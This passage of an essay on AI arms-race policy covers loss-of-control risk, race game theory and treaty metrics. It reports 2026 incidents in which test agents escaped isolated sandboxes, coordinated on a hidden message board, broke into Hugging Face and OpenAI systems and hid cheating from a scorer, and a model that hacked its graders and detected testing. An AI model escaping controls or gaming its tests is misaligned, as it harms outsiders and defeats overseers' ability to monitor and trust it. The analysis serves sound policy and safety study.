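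Beijing's offers as the gap changes would be better evidence. If McGuire is right, a year or two of tighter controls and a growing gap should lead Beijing to send engineers as well as diplomats to the talks, stop asking for chips in exchange for discussing safety, and propose limits that would bind its own developers. Gorbachev made a similar concession when he stopped demanding compensation for British and French weapons. If the critics are right, a growing gap should bring more subsidies for Chinese chipmakers, more secrecy about Chinese models and more military pressure on Taiwan, and China should make its more serious offers when the gap is small. It would also help to know whether Washington offered any limits on its own models once it was further ahead. A Chinese walkout would be harder to interpret, because the Soviets walked out and later returned.

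## What if building the technology is itself the danger?

The argument about leverage mostly assumes that a lead is safe for the country that holds it. That was reasonable for missiles, because a deployed Pershing II threatened catastrophe mainly through its use, whether by decision, error or accident. A frontier model could cause a catastrophe earlier, while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it internally. The main fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. If that can happen, AI carries a self-hazard, meaning that building it puts the builder and everyone else at risk of catastrophe before any hostile use.

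Nuclear weapons raised the same question once, before the first atomic test in 1945, when physicists on the Manhattan Project had to judge whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and went ahead. Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, thought that even Nazi slavery would be better than running a chance of ending mankind, according to a 1959 magazine article quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The physicists understood the reactions well enough to calculate an answer. Nobody can do that for a trained model, and the question arises again with every new model. Biological weapons are a closer parallel in one respect, since germs can escape from the plant that makes them, as anthrax did in the Soviet Union in 1979.

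### How a developer could lose control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Two of them, falling behind and provoking a war, also existed in earlier arms races. The third, losing control of the AI, is new, and the worry starts with how developers train their models.

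Much of that training is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behaviour more likely when it earns a numerical reward. The reward only approximates what the developer wants, so a capable model often finds ways to earn it that nobody intended. Good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals, and the developer may discover which one the model has only when it encounters a situation unlike its training. Frontier models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result less reassuring. Since power and resources help with almost any goal, a model whose goal is slightly wrong could have reason to resist correction.

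This argument is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish a probability. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a survey from the same year, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The argument is strongest for systems well beyond today's. Keeping a six-month lead in current models may add little danger, but the danger should grow as the arming track approaches superintelligence.

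### How much extra risk the hedge can bear

The danger of building the technology adds one term to the earlier payoff table. Let *r* be the extra probability of catastrophe from arming, *C* the harm a catastrophe would do, and *A* the advantage of the hedge over restraint before counting this risk. Arming is better than restraint only while *r* × *C* is smaller than *A*.

Suppose a deal is worth 10 and a catastrophe −100. In the case where arming raised the chance of a deal from 20 to 50 per cent, the hedge was worth 7 and restraint 2. That advantage of 5 disappears if arming adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Where the chance of a deal was 50 per cent either way, the advantage was only 2, so 2 points are enough to erase it. Human extinction is arguably worse than −100. At −1,000, the advantages disappear with only 0.5 and 0.2 points of added risk, and nobody can estimate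 the risk that precisely. A supporter of the hedge therefore needs good grounds for thinking that arming adds very little risk, a question NATO could leave out in 1979.

Only the risk that an American project would add matters to the choice of whether to build. If China will build the same systems whatever the United States does, and its project carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, Americans face that 10 per cent under either policy, so it doesn't affect the choice. How much risk an American project adds depends on how the two projects interact.

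If the Chinese project has a 10 per cent risk of going wrong and the American project a separate 5 per cent risk, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent. Arming has added 4.5 points, nearly all of the American project's own risk, so "they'll build it anyway" is a poor excuse. If the first system built can block every later one, an American win replaces a 10 per cent risk with a 5 per cent one, and arming makes everybody safer. But the American effort might frighten China into hurrying. If that doubled the Chinese risk to 20 per cent and both systems were built, the chance that at least one goes wrong would be 24 per cent, and arming would have added 14 points.

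The strongest case for arming therefore depends on a rival who is already racing and won't race any harder. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this describes China, which they find doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They worry that American talk of a race could make it start. But in September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. Although this is a company's plan and not the government's, it makes it harder to assume that China wouldn't pursue superintelligence.

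Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States is about to develop it and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that considers loss of control and a decisive Chinese advantage equally bad will accept the 10 per cent risk and build.

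The answer depends heavily on treating Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Suppose the harm from extinction is 100 and the harm from Chinese dominance is 30, and that China, too, would lose control one time in ten. Ignoring any benefits, holding back then has an expected harm of 0.2 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30), or 7.4, and building has an expected harm of 10. On these assumptions, building is the better choice only if dominance is more than about 44 per cent as bad as extinction, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to build.

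### Why a close race makes builders careless

So far the risk has been a fixed number, but builders choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so care slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*; otherwise it works.

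A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1 a rival's safe success is as bad to it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead when enmity is 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of success, worth 0.3. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to the second team, because it gives a 60 per cent chance of a success that the team values at 0.5. The second team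 therefore gains nothing by overtaking, but it would gain if the leader were any more careful. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2 and run an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1, meaning that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | No one knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
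|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk, as expected, but knowledge can raise it too. With two teams at full enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent once they can compare their skill levels, because a team that finds itself barely ahead cuts its safety to stay there. The average gap between two random skill levels is one third, so the leader's average safety is also one third, which gives the 67 per cent risk. Arms control usually relies on each side knowing what the other has, and public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models provide some of that knowledge. At an enmity of 0.5, though, the risk is lower when both teams know everything than when each knows only its own skill. That would favour reducing hostility before, or at least while, exchanging information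 about capabilities.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that disaster is certain for a team that takes no precautions and that care always slows a team down. It also leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a hated rival's success. It is still useful for showing two effects of the arming track. A longer lead lets the leader be more careful, as supporters of the hedge would hope. But if export controls and military competition increase enmity, that pushes the leader to be less careful. Doubling a lead from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 leaves the leader's safety unchanged at 0.4.

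### Is a race worth winning?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. People who want the United States to reach superintelligence first generally assume that it would give a decisive military advantage. If so, losing control of it would be about as serious as any failure could be. Loss of control would also be more likely, because the advantage could be decisive only if capabilities jumped too quickly for rivals to keep up or intervene. Such a jump, perhaps from AI systems improving their own successors, would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the result. The danger of building the technology is therefore greatest when winning looks most valuable.

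They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, but the text makes the intended order clear.) A government with these payoffs doesn't need much trust in its rival to hold back. If *x* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*x* and racing is worth 2*x* + (1 − *x*). Holding back is better whenever *x* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

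This result depends almost entirely on valuing a solo win at 2. If winning alone were worth 12, the same table would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would race regardless of what it expected the other to do. Katzke and Futerman justify the low figure by the chances of war, of losing control, and of a controlled superintelligence giving a few Americans enough power to end democracy at home. Someone who thinks all three are unlikely can reasonably keep the 12. Katzke and Futerman also argue only against a race to superintelligence. They accept that the United States could try to keep a general technological advantage over China without joining such a race, which is roughly what export controls do, and that much of the arming track survives their criticism.

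In later work, Rendall and colleagues share this conclusion but are less sure that a rival would go to war to stop an American project. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over a research programme that seems harmless. The same complacency could lead them to underestimate the risk of losing control of the technology, so this is a reason to worry less about war but not about loss of control.

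Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add the size of the lead to the analysis in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. In their model, two countries each choose between pausing, which they assume is perfectly safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They also treat a catastrophe as worse than any defeat by the rival, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors treat the two as equally bad at full enmity. Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes.

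| Outcome | Leader | Laggard | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both think a catastrophe would be extremely costly |
| Trust | Pauses if it trusts the laggard to | Pauses if it trusts the leader to | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
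| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear losing more than catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |

Subversion is the difficult outcome for the hedge. A comfortable lead makes the leader willing to pause, but the pause gives the laggard an opening, which it will pass up only if it is sufficiently afraid of a catastrophe itself. A longer lead may therefore not be enough, and Washington would also have to convince Beijing that the danger is real. American negotiators in the 1980s didn't have to persuade Moscow that a nuclear war would be bad for the Soviet Union. Self-hazard therefore weakens the arming track but gives the negotiating track a stronger basis than it had with missiles, because a country that believes in the danger makes itself safer by holding back.

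The 15 per cent is a debatable assumption. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast for human extinction in these surveys is often around 5 per cent, and 38 to 51 per cent of respondents give at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters on that scale. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and they cover the total risk from AI, not just the risk added by arming. If arming alone added even a 5 per cent risk, that would cancel the hedge's whole advantage in the better of the two cases above. If most of the risk would exist without arming, the hedge could still be worthwhile.

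### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software. The tests ran on isolated computers, and the agents, which are running copies of a model that can take actions, were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these limits, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model behind most of this was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so precautions that began only at a product launch would have come too late.

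Two outside organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and 700 of the agents went on to take part in the attack (METR, 2026). Their motives appear to have been narrow. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the reason they most often gave for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

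The damage was limited. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, but OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected. The outside investigators did not examine how far the break-in went, so this account of the harm comes largely from the companies involved.

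How long OpenAI took to notice may be more worrying than the damage. The agents sent their first unauthorised message on 12 May, during training, and a team at OpenAI saw some of this activity later that month. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI led the company to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

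After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its past hacking tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that three models were involved, and that each behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test that exposed real systems to models meant to attack fictional ones. This is weaker evidence of loss of control than the OpenAI case, where the models worked around existing controls. But it shows that an ordinary human mistake during testing can let a capable model harm outsiders.

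There are other reasons not to overstate these events. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Some agents refused to take part. The investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although many worked on ways to hide their cheating from the scorer.

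The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI gives its public products. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models were less likely to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors knowing what had happened, and the next incident may look different.

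The incidents establish that a frontier model can escape its developer's limits and harm outsiders before it is released, which until recently was mostly a theoretical concern. They don't establish whether the extra risk of catastrophe is above or below 2 per cent. The agents were trying to raise a test score, which is far from a disaster for humanity. Rendall and colleagues cite the reports on the OpenAI case and a security incident report from UK AISI as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. OpenAI called its case a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last one we get.

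### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Supporters of the hedge can accept all of this and still want a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to make its systems safe, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A country only just ahead has no time to spare. The model by Armstrong and his colleagues partly supports this, since in it a longer lead makes the leader more careful.

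The argument works only if the lead survives. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could fully protect its research and model weights from a determined state, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. If China stole an American model during a safety pause, the lead would be gone and the pause would have helped China catch up. They add that very good security is also dangerous, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack the project.

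The leader also has to know what to do with the time. More monitoring and better isolation of test computers take weeks or months of engineering, so a lead measured in months is plenty for that work. But making a system safe when it is more capable than the people checking it is an unsolved research problem. Nobody knows whether it needs six months or twenty years, so the same lead may be too short to help.

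Someone also has to choose to use the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would make safety an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has talked about "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right aims. The argument for building a lead, that China must not catch up, can also be used against pausing. A six-month pause would cut an eight-month lead to two months, and both models above predict the most reckless behaviour when the gap is that small. The leader would then have the least room for caution when its systems were most capable and dangerous.

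The pauses of 2026 suggest that leading companies will give up some speed for safety, even with competitors close behind, which counts against a purely fatalistic view of the race. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays. Anthropic's incidents also led to a temporary halt in training, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

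It is much weaker evidence that a country will use its lead the way Aschenbrenner imagined. Both companies stopped after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, when the faults were known and embarrassing. OpenAI continued with smaller training runs. Its reasons were the incident and the abilities of its next model, and nothing in its account suggests that the American lead over China gave it the confidence to stop. Each company's closest competitors are also American, so a company may have far less time to spare than its country. This is one reason Dario Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together.

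Lack of time does not clearly explain what went wrong in July, either. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning during many of its training runs, but not during these tests. Doing so would presumably have been a far smaller burden than the pause that followed. This suggests that, at today's level of capability, developers can reduce a good deal of the danger of building the technology with little effort and without a long national lead. A longer lead would therefore not have helped much unless OpenAI had used it to apply precautions it already knew about.

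Any part of the lead used for safety is no longer available to the hedge, either as insurance or as a bargaining chip. NATO's missiles could serve both purposes at once, and NATO did not have to use them up to prevent them from destroying its own members.

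## What would an AI agreement count?

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, their negotiators would have to define what the limit applied to. Missile negotiators argued for years over which weapons to include, but they already shared an understanding of what a missile was.

### Launchers and warheads

The Pershing II was a missile of known type and roughly known range. Each additional one meant one more warhead that could reach a certain set of targets within minutes, so both sides could say roughly what an extra missile was worth. The INF Treaty made the calculation even easier by setting the limit at zero.

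Other agreements counted weapons less directly. SALT I froze the number of launchers, mainly silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could see launchers but not warheads. Both superpowers then fitted several warheads to each missile, so their warheads multiplied while the number of launchers held steady. SALT II dealt with this through a counting rule: once a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. Two sides with equal numbers of launchers could still have unequal numbers of warheads, as they would have under Nitze's compromise.

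So launchers were only a stand-in for what people feared. They worked fairly well because a missile can carry only so many warheads, and because a side that wanted to add more first had to run flight tests that the other could watch. An AI agreement could also use a stand-in, as long as both sides understood roughly how it related to the danger and that relation stayed stable for a few years.

Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" logic to AI, in a part of their article that they say Claude largely wrote. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change in inventory. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, adds that nuclear inspectors have materials to inventory, whereas a data centre training a language model differs only in degree from one forecasting the weather. These are good objections to counting dangerous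 uses, but they don't rule out counting some ability or input as a proxy for the danger, as arms agreements did with launchers, so each candidate is worth considering separately.

### Test scores

An agreement would most naturally limit what a model can do, which developers already measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that are scored. ARC-AGI-3 is a carefully designed example. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score compares the number of moves it needs with the number people need.

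The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long histories instead of leaving the model to manage them.

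| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

*GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3.*

Astra's best scores are 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on a different one, and the higher score cost less to obtain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar changes raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The comparison was misleading because Sol had played on the Standard harness, where Astra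 scored 62.7.

ARC Prize reasonably defends both numbers as answers to different questions. A common harness shows how models compare, and a developer's own harness shows what its model can do with tools built for it. A treaty that caps ability would need an upper bound on how well a model could do with any harness anyone ever builds for it. Tests can give only a lower bound, because someone may write a better harness next month.

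A ceiling would also give developers a reason to want low scores, which they could easily get by using a poorly built harness. At present they want high scores, and OpenAI published its post because it thought its models had scored too low.

Averaging over many tests helps with some of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. The method is much like CAISI's, but it uses whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks and adds a number for how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with capability. The ranking matches most users' impressions, and it is fine enough to show that the ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of one another, when the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year.

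The index would be an odd unit for a treaty. Its zero point and scale are arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two halves doubles its weight, so the parties would have strong reason to haggle over which tests to include. Two models with the same score can also have different strengths. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A cap on the index meant to limit hacking could therefore allow a model that is especially good at it.

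### Hours of work

A more intuitive measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. METR finds it by testing the model on software tasks that take people anything from moments to days. A minister could understand a limit such as "no models above 40 hours".

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

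| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reliable |

Under a 40-hour ceiling, Sol would be legal by the first rule and illegal by the other two. None of the rules is obviously right. Cheating isn't the skill the tasks were meant to measure, but a model that can hack its own test has shown a skill, and arguably a more worrying one. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied.

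Part of the trouble is a shortage of hard tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR could write more, but each takes many hours of expert work, and the new tasks may also become too easy for the models. METR also believes that prompts affect how often a model cheats, so the wording of the instructions matters too.

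Even with a better supply of tasks, a model may notice that it is being tested. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, though this is not evidence that Sol held back its abilities. A poor result from a future model could mean either that it lacked an ability or that it hid one, and the two would look alike from outside. A missile on a test range could not detect that it was being observed, but its owners knew who was watching and sometimes disguised what it could do.

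Capability tests are still useful, because a good result proves that a model has an ability, and that is enough to trigger extra precautions. But a limit on capability would have to rely on bad results, and it is much less clear what those prove.

### Operations

Most proposals therefore count an input, usually training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train a model. Engineers can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they use, and the length of the training run. Its great advantage over a test score is that the developer can calculate it before the run begins, so a limit can apply before the model exists.

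Governments have already used training-compute thresholds to trigger legal duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would have covered China's DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

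Compute resembles launchers in that people fear what a developer can do with it, rather than the operations themselves. What a developer can get from the same amount of compute changes every year as algorithms and training data improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft, would after three years take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is still above the limit. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the model would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³, which is less than half the limit.

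Nobody knows how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling. An earlier paper by Ho and others, using models from 2012 to 2023, found that it fell about threefold a year for the main phase of training. The sixfold figure comes from a later paper by Ho and colleagues, which assumes that capability equals *k* log(compute) + *b*, where *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But they estimated *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The second family alone gives a factor of 4, and the third gives 20. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

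MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later phases of training, and estimates progress at 16× to 60× per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the published estimates, whose error bars range from 1.1× to 300×, and gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

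| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Operations needed after 3 years, if 10²⁶ at the start | Time until the model fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3× | Models of 2012–2023 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2 years |
| 60× | MIRI, high end | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

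A compute cap may stay effective for longer than this table suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of a supposed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and those taken from other studies accounted for less than another tenfold. Most of the rest seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run.

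If efficiency gains of this kind appear mainly in large runs, a treaty that bans large runs also slows the gains that would undermine it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review consistent with this, which found that the biggest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and confirm. A cap might also slow improvements in training data, because developers generate some of it with larger models.

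The evidence is thin, though. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at up to about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³, an extrapolation that Epoch AI calls heroic. Epoch AI also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute.

Companies can also make a fixed threshold outdated by using more compute for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. A reporting threshold set at ten times the compute of today's largest run would cover no runs at first, but at that pace the largest runs would cross it in about 20 months.

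### Computing after the training is over

Developers can also get around a training limit without better algorithms by having a model use more compute when it answers, either reasoning for longer or trying many answers and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if it works longer on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a reduction that large would cancel a hundredfold cut in the training limit. Neither the EU's threshold nor the old American one counts the compute a model uses to answer.

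Astra's results on the Standard harness give a sense of the effect. Its training compute was the same in every row, yet the score rose from 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 at the maximum. (With no reasoning at all it scored 35.2, so more is not always better.)

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that adds the logarithm of training compute to the logarithm of the compute used in answering, with a weight on each. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the operations gets the same total if it uses ten times as many to answer. This measure describes ability better than training compute alone, but it is an awkward unit for a treaty because whoever runs the model chooses how much it computes and can change that from one question to the next. The total therefore applies only to a particular answer, and nobody can calculate it when training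 ends.

### Chips and agents

Chips are the closest thing in AI to a missile. They are physical objects with type names from their makers, and counting them covers both training and later use of a model. Because chips differ in speed, Scher and colleagues count them in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, and would ban any group of chips exceeding 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

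If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for an H100, sixteen chips need about five years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²², where monitoring is supposed to start. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the ban but does little to enforce the monitoring threshold. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after three years an 18-day run could achieve what would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ operations at the start, half of what DeepSeek-R1 took.

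A chip count measures capacity. The same thousand chips can train a new model, run an old one for a hospital or sit idle, and the count doesn't change. Estimating danger from chips also takes one more step than estimating it from operations, because inspectors have to find out what the chips were doing. The definition of an H100-equivalent is also open to negotiation, since chips differ in memory and in the speed of the links between them as well as in raw arithmetic. A country whose chips were strong on one of these measures and weak on another would care which one counted.

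Limiting the number of deployed agents would probably not limit how much they do, because operators could get more work out of each one. One agent can do the work of ten by running faster, or split its work among ten helpers that exist for a minute each. Starting another agent also takes seconds, so the number can change quickly. The number does matter, since one misbehaving agent could hardly have done what some 700 did to Hugging Face, and an operator could read it from its own logs. But the total work agents can do depends on the compute available to run them, which again points to counting chips.

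### Does any number mark a real limit?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) raises the deeper objection that AI has no threshold comparable to a country's first nuclear weapon. Even a primitive nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, like that of aircraft carriers or electricity. If so, no score or quantity of compute separates harmless AI from dangerous AI, and any cap is arbitrary.

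This is right about the first bomb, but the dual-track decision was about later ones. Both superpowers had thousands of warheads in 1979, and the value of the weapons they bargained over also rose gradually with their number. Aircraft carriers are a poor example, because the great naval powers did limit them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of carriers each and Japan 81,000. The 135,000-ton limit didn't mark a threshold in sea power, but it was useful because every admiral knew roughly what another 10,000 tons was worth. The treaty's weakness was that it set no total for cruisers, so the navies competed in those until a further treaty in 1930. Developers under a limit on training compute would similarly use more compute when their models answer questions.

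Continuous value is therefore compatible with a limit meant to keep two rivals in some ratio or to slow them both down. It is a harder problem for a limit meant to avoid loss of control. That limit should lie below the point at which developers can no longer correct their systems, and nobody knows where this point is in FLOP, hours of work or any other measure. It may differ even between two models trained with equal compute. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence, if possible, could be an exception with a sharp threshold. Scher and colleagues respond to the uncertainty by setting their limit well below today's frontier, which is prudent if they are right about the danger but very expensive if they are wrong.

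### A crude cap, revised on schedule

Few defenders of compute limits claim that compute measures danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a pragmatic and indirect proxy, to be revised over time with the help of capability tests. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators examine. Using compute thresholds alongside capability tests is sensible, because a test that can't be the basis for a ceiling can still show that last year's ceiling has become too high.

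The parties could schedule some of the revisions in advance. If they expect efficiency to triple every year, they can cut the permitted compute to a third every year and hold capability roughly steady. If efficiency instead rises sixfold each year, the largest legal run after three years will have eight times as much effective compute as at the start. If it rises tenfold, the run will have 37 times as much. If it only doubles, developers will be left with less than a third of the effective compute the treaty was meant to allow, and they will object. Regular tests would catch errors of this size before they compounded for long, but not quickly enough for the parties to rely on tests alone. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' index detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but the same method raised false alarms 38 per cent of the time when the pace had not changed.

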